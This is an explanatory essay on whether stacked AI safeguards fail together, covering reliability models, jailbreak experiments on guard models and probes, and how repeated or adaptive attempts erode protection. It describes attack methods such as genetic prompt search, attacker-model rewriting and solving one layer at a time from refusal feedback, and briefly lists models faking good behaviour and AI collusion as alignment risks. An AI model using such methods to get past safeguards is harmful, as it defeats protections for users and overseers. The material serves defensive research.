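Suppose two AI filters each miss 5% of ordinary harmful requests and 55% of hard ones, and one harmful request in ten is hard. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Although the filters fail independently within each kind of request, together they leak 3.25%, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.25. Hard requests account for more than 90% of those leaks. A third filter built the same way would reduce leakage to about 1.7%, because it would still stop 45% of the hard requests that reached it. This result is more favourable than the beta-factor model's. Leakage has a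 floor only if some requests would get past every filter the developers might build.

Correlation can have a much larger effect. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which every possible version handles 99% of inputs correctly and failures occur only on the remaining 1%. A single version fails 0.58% of the time. Two versions fail together 0.37% of the time, which is 110 times the 0.0034% expected if their failures were independent. Adding the second version therefore removes only about a third of the failures.

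Eckhardt and Lee calculated how variation in difficulty between inputs would affect majority voting. They had no measurements, so they assumed a spread of difficulty that they thought reasonable. Their average program failed twice in 10,000 runs. Voting among five versions cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but if failures had been independent, it would have cut the rate by more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion runs took 17 versions, compared with five under independence. In some of their examples, adding versions eventually made the system worse, because most programs were wrong on the hardest inputs and outvoted the rest. This can't happen in an AI stack that blocks a request whenever any layer flags it, because an extra layer can't let more attacks through, though it can add false refusals. Such a stack works more like a reactor protection system with two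 channels, either of which can shut the plant down.

### Layers that are different by design

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team works in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each method then has its own difficulties, θA(x) and θB(x), and

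chance that both fail = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all harmful requests are short and half are long. Filter A misses 2% of the short ones and 18% of the long ones, and filter B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. Together they leak 0.36%, below the 1% for independent layers. Two separately built filters with A's miss rates would leak 1.64%.

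Littlewood and colleagues warn that a different second method may be so much worse than the first that the harm outweighs the benefit of the difference. If filter B missed 90% of the short requests and 10% of the long ones, its weaknesses would still be the opposite of A's, but A and B together would leak 1.8%, more than two filters of type A would.

Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found one in experimental data, but the case was contrived, and the Knight and Leveson data gave a positive value. The model more firmly supports the modest claim that, if the methods are equally good on average, deliberately different layers should do at least as well as layers that separate teams build in the same way. The size of any advantage has to be measured.

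Aircraft makers have disagreed over whether using deliberately different programs is worth the trouble. Airbus did so in the flight controls of its A320, although the aircraft's certification didn't rely on the difference. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the programs different would have meant restricting communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements.

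OpenAI tried to decorrelate Astra's refusals from its classifiers by training them separately, which raises the same issue. Eckhardt and Lee's model covers separate training alone, and in that model the layers still fail together on hard requests. Refusals and classifier verdicts also come from different processes, which is closer to Littlewood and Miller's case and gives more reason to hope that their failures are less correlated. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that safeguards placed around one model all depend on its behaviour in some way, so an input that pushes the model away from its usual refusals may make several safeguards more likely to err at once. Whether this happens would have to be measured.

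### Two missile layers with a shared fault

Wilkening's two missile defence layers each stop 97% of warheads. If they fail independently, they have a 0.91 chance of stopping all 100 warheads in an attack. A 1% chance of a fault that defeats both layers lowers that figure. As with tracking failures in a single layer, the size of the drop depends on whether the fault strikes warheads one at a time or the whole attack together.

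| Shared fault | Chance that no warhead leaks | Average number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1% chance for each warhead separately | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| 1% chance for the whole attack | 0.905 | 1.1 |

A fault of the first kind might be a warhead that both layers mistake for a decoy. If each warhead has a 1% chance of causing this fault, the chance that none of 100 warheads does is 0.99^100, or 0.37, which reduces the 0.91 to 0.33. A fault of the second kind might be the failure of a command network that both layers use.

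In Wilkening's example of two layers with an even chance of stopping all 100 warheads, common failures between the layers must stay below roughly 0.1% for the result to hold. A common failure rate of 0.1% per warhead would lower the chance from 0.50 to about 0.45, and a rate of 1% would lower it to 0.18. Each layer misses about 8% of warheads, so 0.1% of extra joint failures corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of only about 0.013, compared with 0.22 for the student programs that shared 325 failures.

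Interceptors within one layer are even more likely to share faults, because they are usually copies of one design. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has raised this point.

An AI stack can have both kinds of shared fault. A subject missing from all the training data would let individual requests through, like the occasional warhead that both layers mistake for a decoy. A universal jailbreak is closer to the failed command network, since it opens the whole stack to whoever has it. The table's figure of 0.905 would be too optimistic for that case. It rests on the assumption that chance decides once, before the attack, whether the fault is present, whereas someone attacking an AI system can keep searching until they find one.

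## Do the safeguards around a language model fail together?

Security researchers routinely recommend stacking AI safeguards because they assume that different mechanisms make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no earlier study testing this assumption for any pair of safeguards, so in 2026 they put seven safeguards around a small open model. They attacked the safeguards separately and together, and recorded which harmful requests got through.

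### Seven safeguards and three questions

Two of the seven safeguards check a prompt for odd text. The likelihood filter blocks passages that the main model gives a very low probability, and the anomaly filter looks for unusual tokens without using a model. A guard model, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, judges both the prompt and the answer. Two probes use the main model's activations, one from the middle of the network and one from near its start. The remaining two safeguards change what the main model receives. One is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that encourages refusal. The other sends the model four copies of the prompt, each with a tenth of its characters altered, and goes with the majority of the responses.

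Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their main experiment on Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model they chose because it is easy to attack. They needed safeguards to fail sometimes so that they could study when the failures happen. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of similar age that refuses far more readily. The requests covered 100 harmful behaviours from a public test set. For each behaviour, an automated "genetic" search looked for a working prompt by building on its most promising earlier prompts. The researchers ran every search three times, for a total of 300 searches against each defence.

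"Failing together" can mean three things. The same harmful behaviours might get through two safeguards when the attacker tailors a prompt to each. Two safeguards might fail on the same prompt, which ρ measures in the correlation formula. Or an attacker might get a request through the whole stack, which matters most to a developer. Safeguards that fail together in one sense may not in another. For example, two safeguards might both let through requests about the same poison, but each only in wordings that the other would have blocked.

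### The same behaviours get through

With no safeguards in place, the search succeeded on 74% of behaviours. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated it with different random choices, it succeeded mostly on the same behaviours, and the correlation between runs averaged 0.620. Because this correlation arose without any safeguards, the correlation between two safeguards' failures must be clearly above 0.620 to show that the safeguards share a weakness.

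None of the 21 pairs had a correlation clearly above 0.620. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five were above 0.620, but they were within the range of the three comparisons behind that figure, which ran from 0.564 to 0.658. The guard's correlations with the other safeguards were 0.11 or less. These low values are weak evidence of diversity, because the guard blocked nearly everything and so had few failures to correlate.

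Most of the agreement arose because some behaviours are easier than others to obtain from the main model. After the researchers adjusted for how often attempts to obtain each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model predicts this pattern if its program inputs are replaced with harmful behaviours.

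The adjustment helps to explain the leaks but doesn't reduce them. It suggests that replacing one filter with another may not help much, and that a developer might do better to strengthen the main model's refusals on the behaviours where they are weakest.

### Safeguards that do nothing also agree

In a real stack, the safeguards all receive the same prompt, so Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on the same 800 final prompts from one round of searches. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them. Both passed along the main model's usual answer every time, so they failed exactly when the main model did, which gave them a correlation of 1.000. The anomaly filter blocked seven prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786.

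A high correlation ρ can come from a shared blind spot or from two safeguards that both do nothing. Testing the unprotected model on the same prompts distinguishes the two cases, because results with an idle safeguard correlate perfectly with results without one.

A safeguard that blocks many prompts may still add little protection. The middle probe stopped 514 of the 800 prompts against Llama-2, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway.

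### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the search against whole stacks, in which any one member could block a request. They compared the leakage with the share of behaviours that had got past every member when each was tested alone, which served as the prediction.

| Stack | Predicted from its parts | Measured | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
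| Six, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and scramble-and-vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The six weaker safeguards together leaked less than the best of them did alone, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted. None of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than its stronger member alone. The full stack, including the guard model, leaked seven times in 300 attempts, while the guard model alone leaked nine times, a difference that could be due to chance.

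The prediction of 47.3% already allows for correlation between the safeguards. Assuming independence and multiplying the six leakage rates, as ARI did for its five imaginary layers, would have given about 14%. That calculation also wrongly counts the main model's own refusals six times, because each leakage rate includes them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards, but chance may explain much of it. Suppose that two safeguards do nothing. The search succeeds against each 74% of the time, and with a correlation of 0.620 between runs, it succeeds against both on about 67% of behaviours. A developer would predict 67% leakage for the pair, but one search against the pair would succeed 74% of the time. The prediction is too low because it counts a behaviour as blocked whenever either search fails by chance. The resulting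 gap of about seven points is close to the seven to nine points that the researchers found for their pairs. Whichever explanation is right, the prediction is too optimistic, and the remedy is to attack the assembled stack.

### A different attack changes the ranking

The guard model's excellent result held only against the genetic search. In a further test, a second language model wrote the prompts and revised them after each reply. It typically tried 24 candidates per behaviour, compared with 720 for the genetic search. The table shows each safeguard's leakage under both attacks and the share of 100 harmless prompts that got no answer.

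| Safeguard | Genetic search | Attacker model | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| System prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Scramble-and-vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Most of the rates are lower in the attacker-model column, as expected from a much smaller search. But the guard's leakage rose from 3% to 19%, which a smaller search can't explain. That is barely better than the 22% leakage with no safeguard. The system prompt was useless against the genetic search but did best against the attacker model. It might do worse if the attacker model had more attempts, but a developer who had tested only with the genetic search would have discarded it.

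Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength and its correlation with other safeguards depend on the attack and the model being protected. At one setting, for example, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt from one older type of attack but none from the genetic search.

### What the extra layers cost

The combined safeguards also refused more harmless prompts than the individual tests suggested. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards one at a time, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change what the main model receives, and combining them apparently caused refusals that neither had caused by itself. The stack answered only two of another 400 harmless prompts.

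These harmless prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so refusal rates would be much lower in ordinary use. The researchers set the adjustable safeguards to block only 1% of general instructions. On its own, the guard model let through nine of 300 attempts and refused 26 of 100 harmless prompts. Adding six more layers stopped perhaps two more attempts but caused 57 more refusals.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the best current systems, because the main models had about 7 billion parameters, the attacks used single prompts rather than long conversations, and none of the safeguards came from a company's production system. The grading was also noisy. One of the researchers agreed with the automated grader on 63 of 80 answers about which it had been unanimous. Using human labels where they existed did not change the finding about pairs.

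More fundamentally, the method works least well on good safeguards, because it estimates correlation from failures and good safeguards rarely fail. The genetic search succeeded only 15% of the time against the unprotected Llama-2, and the estimated correlation varied from 0.171 to 0.504 between runs. The six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks on Llama-2, so the prediction of 1.3% was again too low. Its best single layer let through 5.3%. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless prompt.

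### Probes and classifiers make different mistakes

Pairing a probe with an external classifier has looked better in tests on production models. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, which are separate language models that judge the text of an exchange. All three were trained on similar data. The researchers ran them on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

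The two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the larger classifier's. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of any combination, well below the rate for either alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, though it took more compute to run. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, so the better pair's lower rate did not come from refusing more of them.

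This is evidence of diversity, but it doesn't measure ρ, because the comparison used the order in which each classifier ranked the exchanges, not how often two classifiers missed the same one. The researchers also chose the weights for each combination using the same exchanges they tested on, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

These results differ greatly from those for the two probes on Vicuna. The middle probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the 300 prompts from a genetic search that could test candidate prompts against it. The Anthropic experiment used a fixed set of testers' exchanges, so nobody was adjusting them to get past the new probe. The new probe also had a better design. It used activations from the whole network, and its performance fell when the researchers used fewer parts. When human testers later attacked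 a finished system that combined a probe and a classifier, it held up better than Anthropic's earlier versions.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows where such differences might come from. It compares a probe with a classifier made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Type of harmful request | Missed by the probe | Missed by the prompted classifier |
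|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Short, plain requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Automated adversarial rewrites | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe was better on known jailbreaks and long prompts, and the classifier was better on the two hardest types. A system that used the probe's output when its confidence was high, and Gemini's in the other 8% of cases, made fewer errors than either method alone. But the error bars were wide, and the researchers say their methods don't much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

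Methods with different strengths can still fail together. If the five types were equally common and misses were independent within each type, 2.7% of requests would get past both methods, compared with 1.9% under complete independence. The methods have different miss rates for each type, but both miss the same two types most often. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the covariance is still positive.

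Adding a weaker safeguard can help if it makes different mistakes from the stronger one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a gain from pairing a probe with a small language-model classifier, even though the classifier alone performed worse than the probe. The task was to detect high-stakes conversations in general, not jailbreaks.

### Safeguards with a common ancestor

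Developers often make a guard by fine-tuning an existing language model, and two guards made from the same base model might inherit the same weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of inheritance by giving 150 small models safety training and recording how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

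| What two models had in common | Correlation of failure rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a base model mattered more than sharing training data. A prompt that reliably defeated one model also reliably defeated another copy of the same base model 75% of the time, compared with 61% for a model from a separate run on the same data. A developer who wants two guards to differ might therefore build them on different base models, even if the training data overlap.

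That advice is partly guesswork, because the models tested had at most 1 billion parameters and were answering requests rather than judging them. The correlations also compare failure rates over 20 answers, corrected for random noise, so they are not values of ρ for single requests. The figure of 0.779 for models with neither in common suggests that some prompts are harder for every model, although these models had also received the same safety training.

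A second layer can help even when it uses the same model as the first. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* describes a defence in which the main model checks its own answer in a fresh context, without seeing the earlier conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, 20.3% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against the best prompt-side protection alone. A defence that added the self-check and a safety reminder reduced this to 9.7%, and the researchers credit the check with most of the improvement. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 7.0% to 4.0%. False refusals again increased. On harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, they rose from 9.6% with no defence to 19.6% on Qwen, and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

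### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

The same problem arises with methods for making AI systems safe in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques, which aim to stop AI systems from causing harm even if nobody is misusing them. They judged each technique against seven conditions in which it might fail:

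- safety costs more than developers will pay;
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- narrow training on something bad, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely;
- checking a task is not much easier than doing it;
- models apply the lessons of safety training in dangerous ways.

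| Technique | Basic idea | Conditions in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
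| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter activations linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | 2 |

The three techniques that take the fewest resources to add to current models (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share almost all their failure conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this to the techniques' reliance on the same standard training process. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these problems but require far more resources. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly makes both fail. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or fits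 into how companies train their models.

Dung and Mai present these as tentative judgements, and some are debatable. For example, they write in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as prone to neither in their table. Techniques that share a failure condition also don't necessarily fail together. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception, but one might still catch a case that the other misses.

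They argue that research should often favour a technique that fails in unusual ways over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The correlation formula supports this. Suppose an existing layer misses 10% of threats. Adding a second layer that also misses 10%, with failures correlated with the first layer's at ρ = 0.6, reduces the share of threats that get through to 6.4%. Adding an independent layer that misses 30% instead reduces it to 3%.

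### One strong layer or many weak ones?

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) questions whether layering is always the best use of limited resources. An intelligent attacker can probe each layer and target its weakest point. A sufficiently capable one may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort, as a state's hackers might get past ordinary firewalls and antivirus software. In that case, the money would be better spent on one highly secure layer. Extra layers also make a system more complicated, so its designers are more likely to overlook a mistake and attackers have more to exploit.

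OscarD's post also gives reasons for layering, such as diminishing returns from improving any one layer and the chance that a supposedly secure layer has an unknown flaw. A weak layer can also delay an attacker or raise the alarm.

Readers disagreed about whether there is a real choice between improving one layer and adding another. Chris Leong supported the argument with the analogy that nobody would line up six children in front of a tank and call it defence in depth. A commenter called zeshen replied that safety engineers add a second barrier because even an excellent one sometimes fails, and that they don't treat layering as a reason to accept weaker barriers. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so somebody still has to choose.

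Against the genetic search on Vicuna, one strong layer did better than six weak ones. The guard model alone let through 3% of the attacks and refused 26% of the harmless prompts, while the other six safeguards together let through 57% of the attacks and refused 82% of the harmless prompts.

The attacker model's results support the other side, because it got past the guard almost as often as it got past the unprotected Vicuna. A layer is strong only against particular attacks, and the developer doesn't choose the attack. Luo and Han (2026) reached a similar view in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a broader comparison of 19 attacks and 15 defences. No single defence was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. They tested published attacks with fixed limits on the number of queries, which are easier to stop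 than an attacker who searches for weaknesses in the finished combination.

Uncertainty about the strong layer is the best reason to add another. Suppose a developer has a layer that normally leaks 1% of requests, but there is a one-in-ten chance that an undiscovered attack gets everything past it. The expected leakage for a single attempt is then 10.9%. Improving the layer until it normally leaks only 0.1% reduces this to 10.1%. Adding an unrelated layer that misses half of all requests reduces it to about 5.5%.

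The weak layer has to stop some of the requests that get past the strong one, and most of the safeguards around Vicuna would not have done so. It also has to keep stopping them when the attacker tries again. If each new attempt has a 50% chance of getting past the weak layer, an attacker who has already beaten the strong layer will succeed within five attempts 97% of the time.

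## What happens when an attacker can keep retrying?

If every attempt has the same chance p of getting past the whole stack, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Wilkening's formula gives the same result for missiles, with p as the leakage and N as the number of warheads, but someone attacking an AI system can make N much larger. A stack that leaks one request in a thousand gives an attacker a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 3,000. The AI researcher Goertzel therefore argues in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing* that developers should make security claims about whole campaigns of prompts rather than single prompts.

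The table shows the attacker's chance of success if the developer adds another layer to this stack.

| Attempts | Original stack | With a layer that misses half of the leaks | With a layer that misses a tenth of the leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

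Adding an independent layer that misses one request in ten multiplies the number of attempts needed by ten. If the new layer's failures are correlated with those of the existing layers, it might catch only half of the requests that get past them, which only doubles the number of attempts needed. Either way, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% with enough retries. The extra layer delays the attacker and raises their costs, which may be enough if they give up, run out of money or lose the account before they succeed.

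An attacker needs far fewer attempts when the layers share failures. ARI's five hypothetical layers let through 0.001% of attacks if they fail independently, so an attacker would need about 69,000 attempts for an even chance of success. If a tenth of each layer's failures are common to all five, 1% of attacks get through and about 69 attempts give the same chance.

Very low leak rates are also hard to demonstrate. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over 10,000 attempts, a stack must leak no more than about one request in 195,000. Testers would need nearly 600,000 attempts without a single leak to be 95% confident that it met that standard.

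### Asking the same question again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without a jailbreak. They first had each model answer each question once, always choosing the most likely next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each question with normal randomness, and an automated judge decided which were harmful.

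| Model | Questions with a harmful answer on one try | Questions with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these leaks may be the judge's mistakes, since it also had 10,000 chances to be wrong about each question. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would report a leak for 63% of questions whose answers were all safe. This judge's error rate was probably lower, because otherwise Olmo's figure would be much higher than 17.9%.

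Wording greatly affected how often models gave harmful answers, even when nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each question 25 times. For one question, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries with the original wording, but 19% of the time with the most effective paraphrase. An attacker who rewords a request can therefore change the odds of success, and a leak rate measured for one wording may be a poor estimate of the rate for another.

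### Why the average leak rate misleads

After 10,000 tries, 26% of the questions put to Llama-3.1-8B were still blocked. If every question had leaked at the average rate of 1.6% per try, practically all of them would have leaked within 500 tries. The average doesn't show that some requests are easy to get through and others are extremely hard.

A single request with leak rate p is still blocked after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this using earlier researchers' records of attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, covering 159 harmful requests. Each request followed the exponential curve, but on most of the models the average over all requests followed a power law, which falls much more slowly. Under a power law, the share of requests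 still blocked shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens when enough requests have leak rates close to zero. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt leak rates across requests, which describes how common each rate is. If f(p) is approximately C × p^(b−1) for p near zero, then for large k

−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

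C and b are positive constants, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Once most requests have leaked, the left-hand side nearly equals the share still blocked. Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies a density of this form.

After k attempts, most requests that are still blocked have leak rates below about 1/k. Ten times as many attempts lowers that threshold tenfold, and for a density of this form, the number of requests below it falls by a factor of 10^b. The blocked share therefore falls more slowly when b is smaller.

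Llama 3 8B was the exception. Every request got past it within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no group of extremely hard requests, and the share of requests blocked fell faster than a power law.

The table compares two cases with an average leak rate of 1%. In the first, every request leaks at that rate. In the second, the rate varies between requests according to a Beta(0.3, 29.7) distribution. Beta distributions are a flexible family for modelling quantities between 0 and 1.

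| Attempts at each request | Still blocked if all requests are alike | Still blocked if rates follow Beta(0.3, 29.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 34% |
| 10,000 | Practically none | 17% |

In the second case, half of the requests have less than a 0.25% chance of leaking on each attempt, and a minority of easy ones raise the average to 1%. Because b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts beyond about 1,000 roughly halves the share of requests still blocked. To get 95% of the requests through, an attacker would need about 300 attempts at each if all were equally likely to leak, but about 640,000 with the Beta distribution.

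In Eckhardt and Lee's model, variation in difficulty hurts the defender because it makes separately built layers fail together. Against repeated attempts, the same variation helps the defender, because more requests stay blocked than if all had the average leak rate. How much it helps depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who would accept any of several answers can get the easy ones quickly, but one who needs a particular answer may find that it is among the hardest.

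Each failed attempt is also evidence that the request is hard to get past the safeguards. With the Beta distribution above, a request chosen at random has an expected leak rate of one in 100. If it is still blocked after 1,000 attempts, its expected leak rate falls to 0.3/1,030, or about one in 3,400. Wilkening's more general formula allows for the same effect in interceptors.

### Predicting the thousandth attempt

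Testing hundreds of requests thousands of times each is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the results from smaller tests. The obvious method, measuring each request's leak rate p over, say, 100 attempts and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^N, underestimates the chance that hard requests will eventually leak. If a request never leaks in those 100 attempts, its estimated rate is zero, so the developer predicts that it never will.

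Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a Beta distribution to the number of leaks from all the requests together. If α is the distribution's first parameter and n is the number of test attempts per request, they predict

success rate at N = 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α

The formula was tested on three attacks, two models and two automated judges. It used 100 attempts at each of 159 requests to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case where the true success rate was 75.2%, the formula predicted 74.3% and the obvious method predicted 63.4%.

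Their results also show why a ranking based on single attempts can mislead. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt, but overtook it by the 15th. At 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests and the other on 75%. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small α means that risk grows quickly with the number of attempts, but their formula implies the opposite.)

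Angell and colleagues estimate rare leaks in a different way. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from the copy. They then weight each harmful answer x by

P(x) / Q(x)

where P(x) is the original model's probability of producing that answer and Q(x) is the altered copy's. The total weight divided by the number of samples is an estimate of the original model's leak rate. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original directly, and 500 can be enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own model but outsiders can't use it on a closed one.

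Predictions over longer ranges depend on whether the power law continues. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a more general formula for the share of requests still blocked after k attempts:

share still blocked ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a small chance of getting through on each attempt, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. In the experiments, strong attacks produced this faster fall on a small Llama model, while the power law persisted on a stronger OpenAI model.

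Even a small chance of leaking, if it affects every request, can therefore greatly reduce the share of requests that stay blocked. Suppose each request in the Beta example has an extra, independent 0.1% chance of leaking on every attempt. After 1,000 attempts, 13% of requests are still blocked instead of 34%. After 10,000, less than 0.001% are still blocked instead of 17%.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, doubts that there is a fixed power law. In attacks of up to 10,000 attempts on open models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli explains this with a log-normal distribution of difficulty, in which the logarithms of the leak rates follow a bell curve. It implies fewer requests with leak rates extremely close to zero than the Beta distribution does. Biroli also used results from the first 100 attempts to predict the share of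 requests still blocked at up to 10,000. The predictions for two models were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the Beta method of Feng and colleagues.

Biroli also suggests that the exponential fall Halder and colleagues describe might come from the limited size of the test set rather than from the model. After enough attempts, the average over any finite set of requests (400 in Biroli's case) depends almost entirely on the hardest one, and a single request always follows an exponential curve.

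The Beta method seems good enough for predicting results at ten times as many attempts, but less reliable at a hundred times as many. If the exponent keeps rising, a developer who treats an early value as fixed will overestimate how many requests stay blocked. Ten times as many attempts halves the blocked share at an exponent of 0.3, but cuts it to a hundredth at an exponent of 2. Absolute leak rates are less certain than these patterns. When people checked a sample of the answers that Biroli's main automated judge had flagged, they considered only 14% of them harmful. The figure was 79% for a stricter judge, and Biroli's law still predicted the results well with that judge's labels.

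### Refusals that give away the combination

None of these methods describes an attacker who learns from failure. Biroli says that the model does not cover attacks in which each attempt builds on the last. For an adaptive attacker, p changes from one attempt to the next and may rise.

An attacker who learns even a little from each refusal can need far fewer attempts. Suppose the first attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to multiply the next attempt's chance by 1.01. The chance of at least one success then reaches 63% after about 240 attempts and 95% after about 345. Without learning, reaching those chances would take about 1,000 and 3,000 attempts.

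Attackers learn much faster if a refusal shows which layer produced it. By analogy, a lock with three dials of 100 positions each can take up to a million attempts to open if a person can test only complete combinations. If each dial clicks when it is in the right position, the person can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 300 attempts.

If three independent layers each let through one attempt in 100, a blind attacker needs a million attempts on average to get past all three. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt can find something that gets past the first layer, keep it, and work on the next. This takes about 100 attempts per layer, or about 300 in total.

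| Stack | Average attempts without feedback | Average attempts if refusals identify the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers that each pass 1 in 100 | 1 million | About 300 |
| Four layers that each pass 1 in 100 | 100 million | About 400 |
| Three layers that each pass 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion | About 3,000 |

A fourth layer multiplies the attacker's work by 100 if the attacker gets no feedback, but increases it by only a third if the attacker does. The usual argument for layering, that small leak rates multiply into a tiny one, fails against an attacker with feedback even though the layers are fully independent.

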